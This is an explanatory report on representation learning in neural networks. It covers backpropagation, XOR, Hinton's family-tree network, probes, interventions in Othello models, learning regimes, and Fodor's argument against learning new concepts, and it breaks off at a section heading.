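# How learned AI systems acquire new concepts and representations

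## Representations, concepts and what designers leave open

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Its programmers set up a very large adjustable formula, and a training procedure fills in the numbers, so nobody has to write rules for recognising a kitchen or continuing a sentence. The formula often contains internal signals that track things nobody mentioned during training. For example, a program that learned to sort photographs into parks, kitchens and airfields may have one component that responds to trees and another that responds to people's heads. Computer scientists call the learning of such signals representation learning. Engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers have all studied how it happens and when such a signal should count as a concept, but they define "representation" and "concept" rather differently.

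### How a network learns

The building block is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the incoming numbers, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a constant that training also adjusts. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last produces the answer, such as a score for each possible label. The layers in between are called hidden layers. A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, provided the layer is wide enough. But knowing that good weights exist is a long way from finding them, as Freiesleben (2023) points out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation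 of Human Concepts*.

The search usually starts from random weights, so the first answers are worthless. A second formula, the loss, compares the network's output with the right answer and expresses the error as a single number. Gradient descent then calculates, for every weight, how a small change would affect the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and *η* is a small step size. The computer repeats this many times. The loss contains no term for what any hidden unit should respond to.

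### What designers fix

Designers therefore choose the architecture (how many units, in what arrangement), the data, the objective that the loss measures, and the learning rule. A small experiment with the board game Othello shows how much these choices leave open. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as E3 or D6. The objective was to predict the next move, and the learning rule was gradient descent from random weights.

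Nobody told the network that there was a board, that C4 is next to B4, or that discs have colours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising whole games does not explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, a network trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02%. Something in the hidden layers was functioning as a board, and the design did not specify what.

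The designers' choices still matter a good deal because they shape which representations can form, even though they do not specify them. For example, López-Rubio notes in *Throwing light on black boxes* that some architectures learn to recognise scenes without ever developing units for the objects in them.

### Carrying information and representing

An image network can contain units that respond selectively to faces before any training, so finding such a unit does not show that the network has learned about faces. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) examined the last image-processing layer of a standard, untrained image network with random weights. Of the layer's 43,264 units, about 250 on average responded significantly more to faces than to other objects, and about as selectively as face neurons in monkeys. Other units favoured other kinds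 of object. Training does increase the number of selective units. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports substantially fewer in a random network than in trained ones.

Language models pose the same problem. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into thousands of separate features, and then have another language model describe each feature in words. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, scored such descriptions by how well they predicted where a feature was active. In many settings, random networks scored about as well as trained ones, but only in trained networks did features depend less and less on single words in later layers. *SAEBench* (2025) also reports that the trained model did clearly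 better on most tests that use labelled properties. These results suggest that the problem is weak measures and missing baselines.

The underlying trouble is that information is cheap. In the technical sense, one variable carries information about another if knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

*H*(*X*) is the average surprise at learning the value of *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the surprise that remains for someone who already knows *Y*. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though no system treats them as being about age. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with an ordinary rock. Both convey information, but only the thermometer has the function of standing for the temperature.

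*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that an internal state represents a property if the state carries information about the property, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether all are necessary. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. A driver uses the information about the streets to get around, so the map represents the streets, but nothing the driver does depends on the information about the ink.

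Different fields use the word "representation" differently. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts these uses into three levels, without ranking them: states that carry information, states that carry useful information in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. Machine-learning engineers often work with the loosest sense, in which any activity in a hidden layer represents the input. This sense is convenient, but it doesn't allow for a state to misrepresent anything. If a state responds both to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces, it carries information about "face or socket". Calling its response to a socket a mistake requires an account of what the state is for. From here on, this report uses "representation" in the strict sense of a state that stands for something and that the system uses as such. Baek's face units don't meet this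 definition, because the researchers had removed the layers that would have turned the units' activity into an answer.

### Three grades of novelty

A concept is more than a representation because it is a reusable unit of knowledge that groups cases together and helps with more than one task. Authors also differ on how to define concepts. Freiesleben requires that a concept separate the objects it fits from those it does not, and that having it enable its owner to do certain things. López-Rubio uses "categories" for those in networks and reserves "concept" for the human knowledge that people attach to those categories after training.

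"New" can also mean three things. A network may learn a human concept that nobody labelled for it, a distinction that its designers had not thought of, or a concept that no person had. These are very different achievements, and each needs its own evidence.

A well-known example of a network learning a human concept without a label for it is the airplane. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Five of the labels related to aviation, such as "hangar" and "runway", but none was "airplane", and aviation scenes do not always contain one. Yet unit 150 in the last image-processing layer responded strongly to airplanes. On a separate set of photographs, this unit alone distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.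 *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* had reported similar findings in 2014. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best match human concepts tend to matter for many scene types, as we would expect if concepts are reused.

Li and colleagues searched the Othello network for a code that marked each square as black, white or empty, and found none that a linear formula could read reliably. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead tried "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to whoever moves next, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. With hindsight the scheme makes sense, because one rule for legal moves then serves both players. Any child who plays the game understands "mine" and "yours", but the researchers had not expected the network to organise the board that way.

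Showing that a system has learned a concept no person had is much harder. By Freiesleben's definition, a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. Image classifiers seem to rely on some patterns that are not human concepts in this sense, such as fine textures that reliably go with sweaters but that people ignore. Freiesleben speculates that more non-human concepts than human ones are useful for pure prediction. Testing for non-human concepts is difficult because most tests start from labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a concept they lack. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning can only recombine what is already there. If sound, his argument would count against real novelty in any of the three senses.

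### Probes and control tasks

Most searches for a representation begin with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activity. To test whether a translation program's first hidden layer encodes the input language, for example, researchers might run many English and French sentences through the program, record the layer's activity each time, and train the probe to identify the language from those recordings alone. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the layer contains the information in a form that a simple mechanism can extract. For Othello, Li and colleagues used a slightly more flexible probe, which misclassified about 26% of squares with an untrained network and as few as 1.7% with a trained one.

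Failure proves less. The black-and-white probe did badly on a network that held the whole board in another form, and in general a probe can find only the property its makers chose. (Crosscoders, which break the activity of several saved copies of a network into one shared list of features, need no such choice in advance.)

A probe's success can also mislead, because a flexible probe may learn the task by itself. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained probes to label words by their grammatical role. Probes on an untrained network scored within 3 percentage points of those on the best trained network for parts of speech, and within 8 for a finer set of labels. An untrained network scrambles its input but preserves which words went in, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which words take which labels. When trained on only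 1% of the examples, the probes on the untrained network did worse than a rule that gives each word its most common label.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to check how much a probe relies on memorising. They assigned every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A flexible probe and a linear probe were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, at 97.3% and 97.2%, but on random labels the flexible probe scored 92.8% and the linear probe 71.2%. Their selectivities were therefore 4.5 and 26 points.

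The method remains in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the standard baseline. It assumes that the network's activity cannot contain the information needed to predict the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption, after a probe that looked highly selective on the paper's other tests scored 74.5% on random labels.

A control task also doesn't catch a probe that has found a property correlated with the intended one. Yetman describes an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes on a language model's internal representations separated true from false statements with 72% to 97% accuracy. On negated versions of the same statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

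### Interventions

To find out whether a network uses a signal, researchers change it and watch the output. Nanda and colleagues took the direction in the network's activity that their probe had identified with "mine" and added it to the activity at every layer, to turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own. If the network uses this direction, its predicted moves should become the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors against the altered board before the edit and 0.10 after it. Li and colleagues had already made such edits work, even for boards that no legal game can produce. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) studied seven language models trained on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout.

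Interventions can also mislead. If an edit changes nothing, the signal may still matter, because networks are full of redundancy and another part may have compensated. If an edit does change the output, the edited activity may carry several properties at once, and it can be hard to tell which one caused the change. Yetman describes a partial remedy, due to the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, of checking that probes for other properties give the same readings before and after the edit. Even when a network uses a representation, it may not rely on that alone. Late in a game, when almost any empty square is a legal move, the Othello network often computes its moves before it has computed the full board.

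### The sceptics

Freiesleben doubts that networks store human concepts in single units. He argues that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when instances of the concept appear, and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He finds the evidence weak for both conditions. In the early work by Bau's group, a unit qualified as a detector if its active region overlapped with the object by only 4% (shared area divided by combined area), and the best examples reached only about 30%. One network had up to 37 "airplane" units. In the removal experiments he cites, accuracy on the affected classes fell by around 8% on average. He accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts, but he challenges others to show a network in which individual units correspond to a concept and removing them destroys its role.

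Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, raises a concern that better overlap would not resolve. Automatic matching picks the best label from a fixed list, but that label may still be wrong. If people inspect the images instead, they bring their own categories. Where a person sees a plane, the unit may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the images it responds to may not be enough to tell which.

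Removal tests answer much of Freiesleben's challenge. Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of one layer by how much each mattered for recognising ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off those four cut accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and switching off the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy over all scene types barely moved, from 53.3% to 52.6%. Repeating the procedure for each of the 365 scene types reduced average accuracy on the targeted type to 53.0%. This shows that small groups of units matter for recognising particular scene types, but since it took about 20 units to bring accuracy close to chance, it doesn't resolve Freiesleben's doubt about single units.

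It also leaves Räz's question open, because deleting a detector for "white slope" would hurt recognition of ski resorts just as much as deleting one for "snow". Interventions are more telling when the proposed meaning predicts their exact result. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues switched off 20 "tree" units. More than half of the tree area vanished, and the network filled in the parts of buildings behind it. Switching on "door" units added doors to walls but not to the sky. In Othello, no one has to judge the result by eye, because the rules fix which moves each edit should produce. A rival reading of "mine" would have to predict the same moves on every altered board, so it would differ little from the original reading. The airplane unit has not been tested as strictly. Its match with the human category is good but loose, and it gets about one case in seven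 wrong on the separate photographs.

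## How error correction builds internal features

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how it affects the loss. This effect is easy to calculate for a weight that feeds an output unit, because the training data contain the right answer for that unit. Hidden units have no such target. Nobody specified when unit 150 of the scene network should be active, yet training adjusted its incoming weights until it responded to airplanes. To adjust those weights in a direction that reduces the loss, the training procedure has to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to the error.

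Backpropagation is the standard way to build internal features through error correction. According to *Breaking Through*, a textbook chapter on multi-layer networks, Paul Werbos described it in a 1974 doctoral thesis, but almost nobody noticed. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that the procedure could turn hidden units into detectors of useful properties that the programmers had not specified.

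### Backpropagation step by step

Training on an example begins with a forward pass. The program sets the input units, then works out the activity of each layer from the one before it until it reaches the output. Rumelhart and colleagues used the logistic function for *f*, which squeezes any total *z* into the range between 0 and 1:

*f*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

The program then compares each output *y* with the desired value *d*. The loss is half the sum of the squared differences, *L* = ½ Σ(*y* − *d*)². Each output unit gets an error signal, written δ (delta), which measures how fast the loss would rise if the unit's total input rose:

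δ(output) = (*y* − *d*) · *y*(1 − *y*)

The first factor is the size and direction of the mistake. The second is the slope of the logistic function, which is steepest when *y* is 0.5 and almost flat when *y* is near 0 or 1.

Next comes the backward pass. A hidden unit affects the loss only through the units it feeds. Its share of the blame is therefore the sum of their error signals, each multiplied by the weight of the link, and scaled by the hidden unit's own slope:

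δ(hidden) = *y*(1 − *y*) · Σ *w* · δ(unit it feeds)

With several hidden layers, the program repeats this step from the last to the first. Every weight then changes by

Δ*w* = −*η* · δ(receiving unit) · *y*(sending unit)

where *η* is the step size, as before.

Suppose an output unit has an activity of 0.6 and a target of 1. Its error signal is (0.6 − 1) × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.096, and the minus sign means that raising the unit's input would reduce the loss. Hidden unit A has an activity of 0.5 and feeds the output with a weight of 2, while hidden unit B has an activity of 0.9 and a weight of −1. A's error signal is 0.25 × 2 × (−0.096) = −0.048, and B's is 0.09 × (−1) × (−0.096) = +0.009. So the weights from active inputs into A increase and those into B decrease, with A's changing by more than five times as much.

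B changes less because its outgoing weight is smaller and it is already close to its maximum. Units in the middle of their range change most. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a longer account of the method, suggests that this helps keep learning stable.

The example also shows that a hidden unit's outgoing weights determine which way its incoming weights move. This is why the starting weights have to be random. If they were all equal, every hidden unit in a layer would receive the same error signal and change in the same way, so the units would remain identical. Small random differences make each unit compute something slightly different at first, and training then amplifies some of those differences.

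### Exclusive-or

The classic demonstration that hidden units matter is a small problem called exclusive-or. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the answer should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

No network without a hidden layer can compute exclusive-or (XOR). Suppose a single output unit switches on when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is greater than zero. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so *b* cannot be positive. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* must both be positive. Adding those two gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, and because *b* is zero or negative, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* must also be positive. That is the unit's total when both inputs are 1, so the unit switches on when it should stay off. Geometrically, the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, and the two that need an output of 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line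 can separate them from the other two.

Two hidden units solve the problem. One computes OR, switching on when *x*₁ + *x*₂ is above 0.5. The other computes AND, switching on when the sum is above 1.5. The output unit switches on when OR minus AND is above 0.5.

| Which inputs are 1 | OR unit | AND unit | OR minus AND | Output unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | off | off | 0 | off |
| Only the second | on | off | 1 | on |
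| Only the first | on | off | 1 | on |
| Both | on | on | 0 | off |

The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) now have the same hidden code. If we write "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, the four input points have become three hidden codes: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A straight line can separate (1, 0) from the other two. The hidden code no longer shows which of the two inputs was on, but the answer doesn't depend on that.

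*Breaking Through* says that a network needs two hidden units to compute XOR, which is true only if the inputs reach the output entirely through the hidden layer. If the inputs also connect directly to the output, one hidden unit is enough. The obvious design uses a hidden unit that comes on when both inputs are on and switches the output off. When Rumelhart and colleagues trained such a network, it learned a different design after 558 passes through the four cases. Its hidden unit came on when *neither* input was on and switched the output off, while the direct links switched the output off when both inputs were on. Both designs are correct, and the loss does not favour the more obvious one.

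Because gradient descent only makes small changes that reduce the error, it can also get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes things worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues taught networks exclusive-or hundreds of times and saw this twice. Both times the network got two of the four cases right and gave 0.5 for the others, and more training only made the weights larger. Such failures were rare in their other problems too. Extra hidden units sped up learning. In tests by their student Yves Chauvin, the average number of presentations needed fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32.

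In a second small problem, the network had to report whether a row of six units, each on or off, was symmetrical about its centre. Two hidden units were enough. Training gave each hidden unit weights of equal size and opposite sign for mirror-image positions, so a symmetrical row always added up to zero. On each side of the centre, the sizes of the weights were in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible half-rows had a different total, as in binary numbers, and only its exact mirror image could cancel it. The second hidden unit had the same weights as the first with the signs reversed, so an imbalance in either direction switched on one of the two. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of this solution before they ran the program. It uses familiar arithmetic, so it is hardly a new concept in the strongest sense, but the network learned a distinction that its designers had not built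 in.

### The family trees

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) tested whether the procedure used on bit-string puzzles such as exclusive-or and symmetry would also discover the structure of a familiar subject, family relationships. Hinton invented two families, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people and the same shape of tree. Twelve relationship words, from "father" to "niece", gave 104 facts such as "Colin has aunt Jennifer". The network received the first person and the relationship, and had to output the second person, or both people if there were two right answers.

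Each person had a single input unit, so Colin's input was no more like his sister's than like that of a stranger in the other family. Hinton chose this coding to remove every clue about who resembled whom. The 24 person units fed a layer of only six hidden units, and the relationship units fed six others. Two more hidden layers combined the results. To get the answers right, the network had to encode each person in six numbers.

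After the network had made 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, Hinton looked at the weights from the units representing people to those six units. One unit mainly separated English from Italian people. Another encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. A third encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to. Most of the other units did not distinguish nationality, so an English person and the matching Italian had very similar patterns.

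Hinton gives an example of how such properties help. If the first person is old and the relationship is "husband", the second person must be old as well. A hidden unit that captures this rule helps with every such couple, whereas a unit that stores a single fact helps with only one. Backpropagation does not explicitly reward general rules, but a weight that reduces the error on many facts gets a push in the same direction from all of them, while the pushes from unrelated facts partly cancel out.

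None of the six person units encoded sex, although it is probably the first thing people would mention about the members of a family. The first person's sex didn't help the network predict the answer, because every relationship word in the set already fixes the sex of the second person. An aunt, for example, is female whoever's aunt she is. The relationship units did have a use for sex, and one of them only predicted the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that adding a word like "spouse", which leaves sex open, would have created pressure to encode it for people too. The network's features therefore reflected what this set of questions required, and a slightly different set would have produced different features.

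Hinton also tested the network on four facts it had not seen. He trained it twice from different random weights, and it got all four right in one run and three in the other. (Rumelhart and colleagues report only the perfect score in their better-known letter.) Counting which people go together would not have worked, because the first person in each test had appeared in training only with people other than the correct answer. In every test case the network also slightly activated the matching person in the other family, as we would expect if the two trees shared the same hidden code.

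Four test questions and two runs are a small sample. Hinton also inferred the units' meanings from their weights, without switching units off to see how the network's answers changed. Still, the result is stronger evidence than a successful probe would have been, because all the network's information about the first person had to pass through the six units.

### Lazy and rich learning

All these networks changed their hidden layers a great deal, but a network can also leave its hidden units roughly as the random starting weights made them and learn mainly by recombining their outputs. Theorists call this the lazy regime. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the hidden layer changes to suit the task.

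The size of the starting weights helps determine which of these happens, and a network small enough to solve by hand shows why. It has one input, fixed at 1, two hidden units that pass on their totals unchanged, and one output, which should be 1. Both incoming weights start at the same value, and the outgoing weights start at plus and minus that value, so the two contributions cancel and the output starts at 0.

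Two networks with different starting values can end with exactly the same output while their hidden layers change by very different amounts. If the starting value is 10, the contributions are +100 and −100, and training has to create a difference of 1 between them. Moving one incoming weight from 10 to 10.025 and the other from 10 to 9.975 is enough, so the hidden layer changes by only a quarter of one per cent. If the starting value is 0.1, the contributions are only +0.01 and −0.01, and such small adjustments would achieve nothing. Instead, one incoming weight grows tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, and the other shrinks tenfold, to 0.01, so one unit produces nearly all of the output and the other almost none.

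By this measure, the symmetry network of Rumelhart and colleagues was clearly in the rich regime. Its weights started between −0.3 and 0.3, and the largest ended at 14.2.

How much training changes a network's features depends on the relative size of the weights in its layers as well as their overall size. If a single hidden unit starts with an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0, training it to produce an output of 1 raises the outgoing weight to about 0.1 and barely changes the incoming one, so the feature stays the same. If the starting values are swapped, training mainly changes the incoming weight, and the unit starts responding to an input it had ignored. This happens because gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference between the squares of the two weights constant. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2025) extends this analysis to linear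 networks with many units and derives exact solutions for a range of such imbalances. A network's width and the scaling of its output also affect how much its features change.

Good performance alone is not evidence that a network has learned new features. A wide enough layer of random hidden units will include some that respond to combinations of inputs, so a lazy network could solve exclusive-or by adjusting only its output weights. Lazy learning could also use units like the face-selective ones that Baek and colleagues found in an untrained image network. To show that training built new features, researchers have to compare the hidden layer before and after training.

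### Why distinctions arrive in order

When a network learns in the rich regime, it tends to learn distinctions one after another, usually starting with the broad ones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) explained why in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They studied deep linear networks, which have hidden layers but leave out the function *f*, so every unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged. Such a network can compute only what a single layer can, so it can't compute exclusive-or. But it learns very differently from one, because its output depends on weights multiplied together. The mathematics is also simple enough to solve exactly.

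Suppose a network has to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The canary and the salmon move, and the oak and the rose have roots. Each also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Singular value decomposition splits a table of these facts into independent patterns, each with a strength *s* that reflects how much of the table it accounts for. The first pattern covers what all four have in common. The next separates animals from plants. Of the last two, one separates the canary from the salmon and the other separates the oak from the rose.

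Now let *u* be the amount of a pattern that the network has learned so far. Since *u* is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight, and each of these changes at a rate proportional to the other, a pattern that starts small and evenly balanced between the layers grows as

*τ* · d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

where *τ* is a time constant set by the step size. Growth is slow at first because *u* is small, then speeds up, then levels off as *u* approaches *s*. The solution, starting from *u*₀, is

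*u*(*t*) = *s* · *e*^(2*st*/*τ*) / (*e*^(2*st*/*τ*) − 1 + *s*/*u*₀)

Setting *u* to half of *s* gives the time at which the network has learned half the pattern:

*t* = (*τ* / 2*s*) · ln(*s*/*u*₀ − 1)

Strength appears in both the denominator and the logarithm, but the logarithm changes slowly, so the network learns stronger patterns much earlier. With *u*₀ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at about 0.75*τ* and one of strength 1 at about 2.30*τ*. The times for the four living things are as follows.

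| Pattern | Strength | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.05*τ* |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 1.49*τ* |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 2.30*τ* |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 2.30*τ* |

Broad distinctions are learned first because weights multiply across layers, which gives strong patterns a head start that compounds. *Learning useful representations*, a textbook chapter with a worked simulation, attributes the order to broad distinctions causing the biggest errors, but bigger errors alone don't produce it. In a linear network with no hidden layer, a strong pattern also produces a bigger error and gets a bigger correction, but it has proportionally further to go. Starting from zero, every pattern in the table above would be half learned at the same moment, about 0.69*τ*. The order also depends on small starting weights. If they are very large, as in the lazy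 regime, the multiplying factor is nearly constant and the stages largely disappear.

The simulation shows that this order isn't peculiar to linear networks. It used logistic units and a hidden layer of six to learn 22 properties of eight plants and animals. The hidden codes first separated animals from plants, then split each group into kinds such as birds and fish, and finally began to separate individuals. After 5,000 passes, the fine distinctions still lagged behind the broad ones. For the pine, the network gave 0.99 for "living" and 0.98 for "has roots", but only 0.62 for "green". For the oak, which the training data did not list as green, it still gave 0.36. Children also tend to learn broad categories before fine ones, although the developers of backpropagation did not consider the algorithm a plausible account of how the brain learns.

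The theory predicts that stronger patterns are learned first, and breadth is only one source of strength. If the canary and the salmon each had five properties of their own instead of one, the pattern separating them would have a strength of about 2.24, against 2.04 for the one separating animals from plants, and the network would learn the finer distinction first. Frequency has a similar effect, since a pattern that appears more often in the data counts for more. The formula also assumes that inputs are unrelated to each other, as when each item has its own input unit. Photographs and sentences don't meet this assumption, so for large networks the theory is better at explaining why learning comes in stages than at predicting when each stage will occur.

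### The same output from different insides

In the work described so far, error correction builds features that fit the structure of the task, and it tends to find the main structure first. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that we cannot take this for granted. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was the output of a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the program produced altered versions of the networks behind them. There was no target image. To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a layered form with the same behaviour, replaced its weights with random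 ones, and used gradient descent to match the original skull pixel by pixel, which produced a picture that looked identical.

Because the input is a position, each hidden unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units' pictures were a patchwork, and the two halves of the skull did not become symmetrical until the output. Changing one weight in the bred network might open the mouth, and changing another might close an eye, whereas changing any single weight in the trained network distorted the whole image.

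Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's condition a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, with several unconnected mechanisms. "Entangled" means that things which ought to be independent interfere with each other. Their preferred alternative is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and can vary separately. (They use "representation" for the whole internal organisation of a network, which is broader than the sense used here.)

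"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" attributes the difference between the two skull networks mainly to the order of discovery. The Picbreeder skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, so the skull inherited its symmetry. The gradient descent network was trained on the final image from the start. Breeding alone does not seem to explain the difference, because Woolley and Stanley had earlier used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets and got much more bloated networks.

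Kumar and colleagues tested whether the disorder appeared only because they were looking at individual units, while the orderly features lay along combinations of them. The difference remained when they checked other combinations and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They also found similar results with two images besides the skull and with a more conventional type of unit.

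A more serious problem is that nothing in the task favours an orderly representation. The trained network only has to produce one image, every pixel of which is in its training data, and it can do that by drawing each half separately. Hinton's network had much stronger constraints favouring shared features. It had two families with the same structure, a layer of just six units for 24 people, and a small penalty on large weights, and it did end up using one code for both family trees. Training one network on many different skulls might have the same effect. Kumar and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest that it might underlie some cases of sudden late generalisation, but they did not test it.

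The comparison also favours Picbreeder. People chose every ancestor of the skull, and people like symmetry and recognisable parts, so it's not surprising that the network varies in ways people find meaningful. The bred network's structure also evolved along with the image, while gradient descent had to learn new weights for a converted version of that structure. The experiment therefore shows that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internal organisation, but not how often training on larger and more varied data produces the disorderly kind.

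For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as evidence that the model used separate mechanisms for the same arithmetic. Unfamiliar wording could also have disrupted a single mechanism. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but this doesn't settle the question, because the network trained to draw a skull produced a perfect image even though its internal representation was fractured.

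The Othello model provides more useful evidence, from inside a network. Its internal board is orderly enough that researchers can flip a disc by adding a single direction to the network's activity. But later work that Kumar and colleagues cite found that the network fills in the board using many local rules. One applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. A person would apply one rule for trapped discs anywhere on the board.

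## Whether a system can learn a concept it could not already express

Hinton's family-tree network started with random weights and ended up with a unit that tracked a person's generation. Most people would say it had learned something new. Between 1975 and 2008, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no one can learn a new basic concept, and that when we seem to learn one, we are finding out where a concept we already have applies. Very few people accept his conclusion, but it has been surprisingly hard to say where the argument goes wrong.

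### Fodor's argument

Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, explain the argument through a typical psychology experiment. A volunteer looks at a series of cards and says which ones are "flurg", a made-up word, and the experimenter tells her each time whether she is right. Suppose "flurg" means green. She may first guess that it means circular, discover that a red circle doesn't count, and eventually settle on green. But she could not have considered this meaning unless she could already think of things as green, so she has only learned which of her existing concepts the word goes with.

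The full argument goes like this:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them against evidence.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts she already has.
3. A primitive concept is not made of other concepts, so a hypothesis about what it is has to use that very concept.
4. So nobody learns a primitive concept.
5. Virtually all concepts behind single words are primitive.
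6. Any concept that we have without learning it is innate.
7. So virtually all concepts behind single words are innate.

Fodor uses "concept" to mean a component of thoughts, such as DOG in the thought that the dog is asleep. He does not require a concept to help with more than one task.

Fodor's evidence for step 5 is a long history of failed definitions. For example, painting something isn't just covering it with paint, because an exploding paint factory covers bystanders with paint without painting them. Requiring that a person do the covering isn't enough, because someone who kicks over a bucket of paint and covers her shoes hasn't painted them. Requiring that the person do it on purpose isn't enough either, because Michelangelo deliberately covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. Fodor also denied that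 concepts are summaries of typical cases, because such summaries don't combine properly. A typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

An adult knows at least 60,000 words, so the conclusion implies a huge innate stock of concepts, including MODEM and CARBURETTOR. Fodor thought that experience might "trigger" these concepts without teaching them. He ended the 1981 version of the argument by admitting, "I am not convinced myself." But *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) recounts that he went further in 2008 and argued that nobody can learn even GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, since the correct hypothesis already contains that concept. He did allow that people might acquire concepts without learning them. They would learn a stereotype, and some brute process in the brain would then turn it into a concept.

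Laurence and Margolis show that Fodor's argument can do without step 1, so neural networks don't escape it just because gradient descent doesn't look much like hypothesis testing. Fodor can instead say that every concept is either built from primitives or innate, and that most word-sized concepts aren't built from anything. Rule and Piantadosi also give a version of the argument for networks, in which the architecture fixes in advance every setting the weights could take, each setting is in effect a hypothesis about how to answer, and training only moves from one setting to another. On this view, the generation unit was available to Hinton's network from the start.

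### Distributed over what?

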